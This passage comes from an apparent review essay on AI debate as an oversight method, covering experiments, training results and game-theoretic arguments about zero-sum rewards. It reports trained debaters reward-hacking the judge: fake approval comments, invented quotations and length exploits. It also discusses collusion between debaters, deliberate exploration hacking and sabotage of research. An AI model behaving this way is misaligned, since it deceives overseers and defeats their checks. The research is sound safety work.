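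Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after people had talked it over, so taking a vote without discussion worked at least as well. People's confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Of the answers given with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right, but these made up little more than a quarter of the total. A developer could use only these verdicts as a training signal, but would have to discard most of the judging.

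Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models. These judges usually knew the subjects already.

| Model judging | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, went from fairly well informed to guessing.

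The researchers then used instructions to give the models true or false beliefs about the general subject. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% accuracy before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model instructed to believe something is a doubtful substitute for a mistaken person, since it may be obeying the instruction rather than weighing the evidence. Still, the results show that developers can't assume a debate that helps human judges will also help the models that replace them.

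### Checking costs and gaps in strength

In most of these experiments, the judge could check as much as it liked, but *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies a game in which checking is limited. A sender has private information, such as a medical history or the condition of a used car, and writes a message to a receiver. Only some of the sender's claims can be checked. The receiver checks claims within a limited budget, then estimates the truth. Checks can be unreliable, but if a perfectly reliable one contradicts a claim, the sender is penalized. There is no opponent, so the game resembles a consultancy in which the judge can investigate.

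Mahmud and colleagues had five language models play both sides in recruitment, insurance and used-car sales. They distinguish fabrication (lying about something checkable), exaggeration (misstating something uncheckable) and omission. The mix of the three changed with how much the receiver could verify. In their example, an insurance claimant reports a genuine laboratory test that supports the diagnosis but leaves out the risk factors. The receiver notices the gap but links it to the severity of the symptoms, and so assesses the claim too favorably. Checks can therefore prevent lies about test results and still leave the receiver with a wrong assessment.

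The models that persuaded well were often poor at resisting persuasion. Receivers were harder to mislead when their instructions included a playbook drawn from successful earlier games. Models can therefore learn some scepticism without retraining, at least towards senders like those in the playbook.

A judge also has to assess debaters that are stronger than it is. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They measured the gap in strength with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict results. A 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and at most 13.5% of the time in the other three games. Debate's success rate also fell as the gap widened. This is compatible with Elasky and colleagues' results, because a larger gap makes the critic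 more likely to know something the judge doesn't, but may also leave the judge unable to check what the critic says.

### Training debaters to win

The theory's predictions about incentives apply to debaters who have learned to win, but most of the models in these experiments were never trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters to do this. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses one model's verdicts as another model's reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

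Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution within a word limit, and a weaker model judges whether her final answer is correct. The judge gives eight separate verdicts. Alice's payoff is the share of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's is the remaining share. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum one. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions. This model is trained in both roles, but the judge is not trained. In the baseline, the judge reads Alice's solution without any criticism.

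| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Reward from the known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. Its advantage at peak accuracy was only two points, based on four debate runs and three baseline runs. The difference was larger after the peak. In the baseline, the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth, and Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. With debate, both her accuracy and the quality of the judging held up much longer. This matters for problems without known answers, because a developer who can't measure accuracy won't know when to stop training.

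In the baseline, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or Bob, as though somebody had already approved her work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. She did not learn to do this when she faced a real Bob, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Bob's behavior is less encouraging. The researchers told him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end, he rarely conceded. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. He behaved the same way when told to attack her solution as strongly as possible, so the reward determined how he argued, not the instruction. The concession game predicts this behavior, because a debater who loses by conceding and might win by objecting learns to object.

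Until the researchers limited the length of his criticism, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate leads players to exploit the judge unless a developer restricts them. Their limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but could also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. They cite another recent training experiment in which the proposer, in Alice's role, became more accurate while the critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious criticisms.

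They also tried a weaker judge, which had to answer in fewer than fifty words without reasoning first. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply improved the judging and raised her accuracy nearly to the level she reached with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals did not help, but their critics were untrained and had no reason to bluff, and rebuttals may help little until the critic has learned to lie.

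In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for the truth. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge was either too erratic or too stubborn for Bob's knowledge to help much. In the theory, the debaters know the state, and the honest one wins if the judge can recognise a refutation. In this experiment, convincing the judge was harder than knowing the state.

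*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, tests a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each. A weaker model, acting as judge, scores every pair. The researchers then select the solutions that would score best, assuming the critic also selects its most damaging criticisms. This imitates a zero-sum game by selecting from what the model can already write. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge scored highest without a critic raised the judge's scores but made the solutions worse. Adding a critic reversed this, but choosing the most damaging criticism rather than a random one made no measurable difference.

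The experiment used 28 questions and could have missed a small effect. Its method also can't find a trick that works on every question, such as writing in the voice of the judge, whereas training can. This may be why Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the critic. In their work, Alice did no better with a critic that did not learn alongside her than with no critic. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to get past it.

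### From a trained model to an equilibrium

The two-debater result has optimal play as its fifth premise, and the more hopeful theorems about debate also rely on it. Present models do not play optimally. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) takes its title from its main finding, which came from an experiment with 145 scenarios and models that had not been trained for debate. If a model's beliefs are mostly true, this effect gives the honest side an advantage even when the judge cannot check any of the claims. But the advantage comes from imperfect play, and training debaters to win would tend to remove it, because a debater could win more often by learning to argue equally well for what it does not believe.

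Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before applying an equilibrium result to a trained system. They consider a hypothetical system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The argument that it won't depends on four claims: training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, the system rarely gives wrong answers at such an equilibrium, continued training keeps errors rare once the system is in use, and the company can tolerate the few errors that remain.

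How close is close enough depends on how much honesty pays. In prover-estimator debate, with the payoffs from the earlier example of 99 papers, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/16. If she answers only a share a of the questions correctly, a good enough Bob can hold her to about a/16. Suppose that training leaves each of them within δ of the best reply to the other. Then

a/16 + δ ≥ 1/16 − δ, so a ≥ 1 − 32δ.

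With δ at 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that Alice answers 68% of the questions correctly. With δ at 0.001, it guarantees about 97%. Protocols that check one random branch of a deep argument require training to get even closer to optimal play. In the five-level example, honesty improved Alice's chance of winning by as little as 0.1 percentage points, so training that stops within one percentage point of optimal play might not make her honest.

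A developer also can't tell from the win rate whether training has converged. Two copies of a model that learn rock-paper-scissors by playing each other may both play rock, then both switch to paper, then to scissors. Every game would be a draw, even though their strategies never settle. Mahmud and colleagues found rock-paper-scissors relations among language models, in which the best model depends on the opponent and the results form no consistent ranking.

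Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by having Alice play against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. At first, each did better against the other's versions as training went on. Bob seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and Alice at about 40%. The researchers saw no clear cycling, which is reassuring, but they compared versions no more than 5% of the training run apart, so they could have missed a slow cycle. A stable result could also mean that both debaters had got stuck.

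Theory gives some assurance that play can converge to an equilibrium. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single strategy all along. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is at most ε, their average strategies are an equilibrium to within 2ε. Standard methods keep regret low, but they have to update a weight for every possible action, and debate has too many. There are about 10⁶¹¹ possible speeches of 130 word fragments if each fragment is one of 50,000.

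Xinyi Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, study players who can instead ask an oracle, such as an AI system, for a good action. They give an efficient method whose regret depends only on the logarithm of the number of actions. For these speeches, that logarithm is about 1,400. But the method requires an oracle that finds good actions. Its guarantee for zero-sum games also applies to the average of all the strategies the players use, while a developer would normally deploy the last one.

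Training can reward only what a debater tries. Suppose a debater would win with a certain counterargument but uses it only once in a million debates. At 1,000 debates per training step, the counterargument will appear about once in 1,000 steps, and training may take a long time to reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues are more concerned that a capable system could deliberately avoid an argument because it does not want training to reinforce it, which they call exploration hacking. The debaters would then appear to have converged, even though one of them could do better.

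One test they propose is to stop training Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her reward falls a long way, Bob had been missing good replies and the two were not at an equilibrium. If it doesn't fall, that is some evidence that they were, though the extra training could miss the same replies. Buhl and colleagues suggest other methods, such as examining the model's internal workings, but say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. Kenton and colleagues did find that training overcame instructions to give wrong answers. Alice's accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the same peak. This result may not carry over to a model that is trying to protect its own way of behaving, because such a model may never try the better strategy, whereas one that follows a bad instruction will still try it some of the time.

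Even a perfect equilibrium depends on the judge, so Buhl and colleagues also have to assume good human input. They leave out questions that involve value judgments, partly because they expect people's errors on the remaining questions to be less systematic. The results with human judges don't settle whether this assumption holds. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiments judged whole debates about subjects they did not know, whereas in a recursive debate they would judge one small claim. People may do much better on small claims, but a trained debater will steer the debate towards the ones they get wrong. None of these experiments measured how often people err on claims that a debater has chosen because people are likely to get them wrong.

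## Whether the contest has to be zero-sum

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic helped some of the judges even though it could endorse the proposer's solution and both could win. The two-debater result also casts doubt on the value of opposition. Because that game is zero-sum, every equilibrium gives Debater 1 the same chance of winning whichever answer is correct. A developer might therefore want to reward the debaters for cooperating. Vojtěch Kovařík, a co-author of the feature debate paper, argues that this would probably break the method.

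### The case against shared rewards

In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Kovařík treats debate as a way to help a person find flaws in an AI system's answer. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. If a developer rewards a system whenever a person likes its answer, the system will give answers that seem good, including some with disastrous hidden flaws.
2. People often cannot find such a flaw but can confirm it once somebody points it out.
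3. A second copy of the system can look for flaws. It gets 1 and the first copy gets 0 if the person accepts that there is a flaw. Otherwise the first copy gets 1 and the second gets 0.
4. The second copy will point out a flaw only if doing so raises its own reward.
5. If the debaters' total reward depends on what they say, pointing out a flaw can shrink the total, and the second copy may lose more from this than it gains by winning.
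6. The total should therefore be fixed.

Kovařík describes two changes that would probably improve a discussion between people but could ruin a debate. One is to penalise both debaters if the debate is inconclusive. The other is to reward both if they each propose a good solution.

To illustrate the first, he imagines a debater that notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carries a 10% risk of confusing the judge. Suppose the debaters start with equal chances, a win is worth 1, and the extra 5 percentage points apply whenever the judge is not confused. The debater's expected payoffs are then as follows.

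| Effect of confusing the judge | Debater says nothing | Debater points out the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Draw, worth 1/2 to each | 0.5 | 0.545 |
| Loss for both, worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

If confusion counts as a loss for both sides, a debater does better to keep quiet about a fatal flaw unless mentioning the flaw would raise the debater's chance of winning by more than about 5.6 percentage points.

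Kovařík's example shows that the penalty can suppress real criticism, but the penalty also gives debaters a reason not to confuse the judge. If confusion counts as a draw, a debater with a 20% chance of winning can raise its expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.5 by confusing the judge. No zero-sum rule removes this incentive, because a debater gains from causing confusion whenever its share of the reward after a confused debate exceeds what it expected to win otherwise.

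The second change can lead the debaters to collude by not pointing out each other's flaws. Suppose each debater's answer has a hidden flaw that the judge will recognise if the other debater points it out. If the judge finds the answers equally good or bad, a coin toss normally decides the winner. Under the changed rule, both debaters win if the judge likes both answers. The table shows Debater 1's payoff.

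| Debater 1 | Debater 2 | Only one can win | Both can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | Stays silent | 1/2 | 1 |
| Exposes the flaw | Stays silent | 1 | 1 |
| Stays silent | Exposes the flaw | 0 | 0 |
| Exposes the flaw | Exposes the flaw | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When only one debater can win, each does better by exposing the other's flaw, whatever the other does. When both can win, both staying silent about the flaws is also an equilibrium, and it gives each debater twice the reward they get when both expose them.

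A developer could try to prevent collusion by rewarding criticism without keeping the total reward constant. Suppose Alice, who gives the answer, receives 1 if the judge accepts it, and Bob, the critic, receives b if he exposes a flaw. Each gets 0 otherwise. Two copies of a model play repeatedly, swapping roles after every debate. If b is 0.8 and every answer has a flaw, each copy averages 0.4 per debate if they expose every flaw and 0.5 if they never object. If b is 1.2, the copies do best if Alice always plants a flaw for Bob to find, which earns each of them an average of 0.6. When b is exactly 1, neither kind of collusion raises their average reward, because the total is the same whatever they do.

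These pacts matter only if the systems take later debates into account. In a single debate, Bob would expose the flaw for any positive b. Debaters can therefore have a motive to criticise each other without a zero-sum game, but a fixed total protects better against collusion. A developer can fine a debater and keep the total fixed by crediting the fine to its opponent, as with fines for lying.

### Debaters that only seem opposed

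The developer controls the rewards, but a trained system may pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training. A commenter on Kovařík's post imagines a judge who rewards a debater by pressing a button. One debater might learn to want its button pressed, while the other might learn to want no current to flow through that button. Both could then get what they want by persuading the judge to cut the wire before pressing the button.

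Debaters with exactly opposite aims can also cooperate if they disagree about the facts. Suppose each has an even chance of winning the debate, but one is 80% sure it will rain tomorrow and the other is 80% sure it won't. Both would rather persuade the judge to let the weather decide the winner, since each would then expect an 80% chance of winning.

Kovařík agrees that this can happen, but says he was assuming that the debaters are copies of each other, which would rule out most such cases. He also distinguishes three problems: stopping debaters from working together against the judge, making sure they try to win only through words, and making sure the answers they argue for are safe and useful. His case for zero-sum rewards concerns the first problem, and he expects most solutions to it to leave open whether the answers are safe.

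### A score that rewards conceding

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski starts from a similar view of debate but reaches the opposite conclusion. He assumes that if a proposal is bad, someone could explain why to the judge, and that the same is true of bad objections, bad replies to objections, and so on.

He objects to how zero-sum scoring affects a debater that has already lied. If the judge gives a single verdict at the end, conceding guarantees a loss, so the debater does best to keep attacking its opponent's honest arguments, even if it has only a slim chance of winning.

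Demski would instead have the judge score every turn. If a statement seems to defeat the previous one, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A concession or an unconvincing statement scores 0. The points add up over the debate, which may end at random after any turn.

In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first system suggests buying a kitten. The second replies that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the first system has −2 points and the second has +1. The first system answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. This convinces the judge too, so both scores are now −1, and the second system concedes. The points it has already lost don't affect its decision, because it cannot recover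 them by conceding or continuing to argue.

The loss has to be larger than the gain. Let p be the chance that the debate ends after a given statement, and let r be the chance that, if it continues, the opponent defeats that statement. If a defeat costs L points, a debater that makes a convincing statement and concedes if defeated can expect

1 − L(1 − p)r.

When L is 1, this is positive for any p above 0, so a convincing lie is always better than conceding, because the debate may end before the opponent can answer the lie. When L is 2, conceding is better if r is greater than 1/[2(1 − p)]. The next table uses a 10% chance of the debate ending.

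| Chance that the opponent defeats the statement | Expected score if a defeat costs 1 | Expected score if a defeat costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.10 | −0.80 |
| 80% | +0.28 | −0.44 |
| 50% | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| 20% | +0.82 | +0.64 |

An honest opponent that can refute a lie at least 80% of the time gives a liar good reason to concede. But the same calculation applies to true statements. If a liar could convincingly "refute" an honest objection 80% of the time, the honest debater would expect to lose 0.44 points by raising it and would do better to let the original lie stand. Demski estimates that honesty is the better strategy only if lying convincingly is more than twice as hard as telling the truth.

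Each successful objection also lowers the combined score by 1, so the debaters share an interest in fewer objections. Demski recognises that if every statement, true or false, has a convincing refutation, his game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by hurting the other more. The debaters could then cooperate by not objecting, which would keep debates short. Honest debates would also be short, because honest debaters would concede early. A developer who sees only short debates therefore can't tell whether the answers are good or the debaters have stopped criticising them, and has few later turns on which to train the debaters.

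Demski argues that another advantage of his scheme is that a developer could penalise both debaters for lying, if researchers could detect lies by examining a model's internal workings. In a zero-sum debate, he says, one side is always supposed to lie, so the penalty might stop training from making progress. This objection is fair when the developer assigns the answers, but in the original proposal both debaters can give the true answer.

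### What Demski and Shah conceded

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned in the comments whether the new scoring solved anything. His argument depends on whether a debater can always answer an honest argument with a convincing lie.

If a liar can't answer every objection, then in a long enough debate the honest debater eventually raises one it can't answer and wins under ordinary zero-sum scoring. The liar may keep arguing to the end, but this doesn't help it, so honesty is still the best strategy.

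If every honest argument has a convincing refutation, nothing in the game distinguishes honest play from dishonest play, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Under Demski's rule, the first debater could open with a lie, and the second would concede to avoid losing 2 points. The two-debater result rests on much the same reasoning. When the same moves earn the same points in both states, changing the points doesn't connect the outcome to the truth.

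Demski conceded that he had given little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring, and added a note to the post. The benefit he had claimed depended on assumptions under which debate would probably fail anyway. He still hoped that honest refutations would be easier to find during training, even if a sufficiently clever debater could always find a dishonest one.

Shah conceded two smaller points. He had claimed that, under Demski's assumptions, every question with a correct answer can be broken down into smaller questions that a person can check. Demski objected that a judge might see through every bad argument even if no convincing argument exists for the correct answer, and Shah agreed that his claim didn't seem to follow. He also accepted that honesty might be only a weak equilibrium under zero-sum scoring. If the last speaker usually wins, a debater whose opponent has told the truth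 may do just as well by lying as by conceding.

Demski's complaint is more convincing as a point about training. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to object almost every time, and a judge who makes mistakes will sometimes side with a debater that never gives up. But Demski's remedy gives the debaters a shared reason to stay silent, which is the problem Kovařík wanted to avoid.

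### When opponents choose the tests

Opposition has a much larger effect in a model from economics. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) studies senders who inform a receiver by choosing tests. Each sender chooses a test before anyone knows its result, and cannot hide or alter the result afterwards. The senders' payoffs depend on what the receiver finally believes, and always sum to zero.

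For example, suppose answer A has a 30% chance of being correct and the judge picks A if at least 50% sure of it. Debater 1 wins if the judge picks A. If Debater 1 is the only sender, it can choose a test that A always passes if correct and passes with probability 3/7 if wrong. A pass leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of A, so Debater 1 wins whenever A passes, which is 60% of the time. The judge is right 70% of the time, no better than always picking B.

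Debater 2 can reduce Debater 1's chance of winning to 30% by choosing a test that always reveals the correct answer. A weaker test would raise that chance. If the test detects a wrong A only 80% of the time, the judge is 68% sure of A when the test detects no error, and Debater 1 wins 44% of the time.

Either sender can reveal the state, so each can guarantee itself the payoff from full revelation. Neither can get more than this in equilibrium, because one sender's gain is the other's loss. Ravindran and Cui prove that with two states, the receiver learns the state in every equilibrium unless the senders are indifferent to everything they could reveal. With more states and a single receiver choosing among a fixed number of actions, the receiver learns enough to choose the best action, except in special cases involving ties. In this model, adding a sender who makes the game zero-sum cannot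 reduce what the receiver learns.

The payoffs don't have to be exactly zero-sum. As they get closer to zero-sum, the senders typically approach full revelation. When the payoffs are far from zero-sum, the effect of competition is ambiguous. Two senders with identical interests can give the receiver exactly the information that either would have chosen to give alone. Ravindran and Cui also find cases in which adding a sender, or increasing the disagreement between senders, creates an equilibrium less informative than any that existed before.

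Even zero-sum competition can reduce information if the senders have too few tests to choose from. In one example, the receiver starts undecided between two states. The first sender gains only if the receiver's belief in one of the states ends at exactly 25% or 75%, and the second only if it ends at 26% or 74%. Either sender alone would choose a test that produced the beliefs it wanted. When both take part, each chooses a test that reveals almost nothing but would move the receiver away from the exact beliefs its opponent needs. The receiver's belief ends between about 47% and 53%, so the receiver learns less than it would have from either sender alone.

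Commitment makes this model very different from cheap talk. In cheap talk, a debater can say "A passed" whether or not A is correct. In Ravindran and Cui's model, the result of a test depends on the state, and the sender must let the judge see it. The judge could therefore learn something even from a single sender, and competition only makes the senders choose more revealing tests.

AI debaters usually know the answer before they argue. Ravindran and Cui allow senders to start with some private information, as long as it never makes them nearly certain of the state. Their result still holds for typical preferences, because a sender can choose a test strong enough to outweigh anything its opponent's choice of test reveals. The result doesn't cover debaters who know the state for certain. If those debaters can also predict how each test will turn out, a liar can pick a test that its false answer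 will pass, even if it has to choose in advance.

The honest debater can still demand a test that the false answer will fail, if such a test exists and the judge can trust its result. The debate is then much like one in which every false claim can be refuted. But the model assumes that each sender can fully reveal the state, and debate is most useful on questions where it is unclear whether anyone can.

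### Whether the judge needs a second debater

A judge who knows how an honest opponent would argue could take the opponent's place. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) use this idea in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* to check AI outputs without revealing confidential data. They start with debate rules under which an honest Alice almost always wins if her claim is true, and an honest Bob almost always wins if it is false, whatever the other does. They then replace Bob with the judge.

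1. The judge follows honest Bob's strategy and sends Alice the messages that he would have sent.
2. At the end, the judge applies the original rules to the exchange.
3. If Alice's claim is true, she still wins, because she could beat any Bob, including this one.
4. If her claim is false, she still loses, because honest Bob could beat any Alice.

The result is a single-prover argument, in which one system tries to convince a checker. Its bounds on the chances of rejecting a true claim and of accepting a false one match those of the original debate with honest Bob.

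The judge now has to do Bob's work as well. If Bob consults q₂ human judgments and the judge consults q, the new checker consults up to q + q₂, and the computing times add up in the same way. The construction therefore requires an honest Bob who can work efficiently, which Chiesa and colleagues take to mean that his computing time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. It does not cover the original PSPACE result, where Bob may need unlimited computing power, or prover-estimator debate, where Bob's strategy depends on Alice's.

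Having a separate Bob reduces the judge's work in a protocol described by Holland and colleagues. Alice claims that a computation involving random steps gives a certain result with probability at least 2/3. For each bit in the record of the computation, she states the probability that it will be 1. Bob can accept each probability or stop the debate to dispute it, and Alice wins if he disputes none of them. If the record is 1,000 bits long, Bob may have to examine 1,000 probabilities, but the judge settles at most one dispute. A judge who took over Bob's role would have to examine them all.

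The proof that Bob is replaceable doesn't depend on his reward. If a developer could write down Bob's strategy and run it, it wouldn't matter whether the original game was zero-sum. For most questions worth debating, nobody knows how to write down the strategy, so the developer has to train a system to find it, and then the reward matters a lot.

Other methods need no opponent and still require little checking. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen and colleagues, describes such methods for two cases. In the first, the computation tolerates a few wrong human answers. In the second, a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple algebraic formula, gives the answers to all the questions, which lets the judge check many answers together. But there is little reason to think that human judgment follows such a formula.

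Chiesa and colleagues instead have each person digitally sign every judgment they make. A single system can then give a short cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed procedure and used only genuine judgments. This replaces trust in an honest opponent with trust in the people who sign. But somebody has to make and sign every judgment the procedure calls for, whereas debaters can predict most of them and leave only a few for a person. The method seems better suited to databases, laboratory tests and other sources that can easily answer many questions.

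When human time is scarce, a second system is useful mainly because it searches for flaws the judge has no time to find. This doesn't necessarily require a long contest, since a single criticism gave most of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings.

### What opposed rewards add

In the earlier example of an argument with 100 lines, the judge relied on Alice's opponent, Bob, to choose the one line to check. Making Bob's reward the opposite of Alice's gives him a motive to name the false line, and because their rewards add up to a fixed total, they can't both gain by hiding it. But if the judge can't check the line Bob names, he has the same motive to call a true line false.

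Kovařík says that whether a debate's answer is safe ultimately depends on how good the judge is. He would not be sure whether to bet on the right answer winning if someone in the Middle Ages had used debate to ask whether the Earth goes round the Sun.
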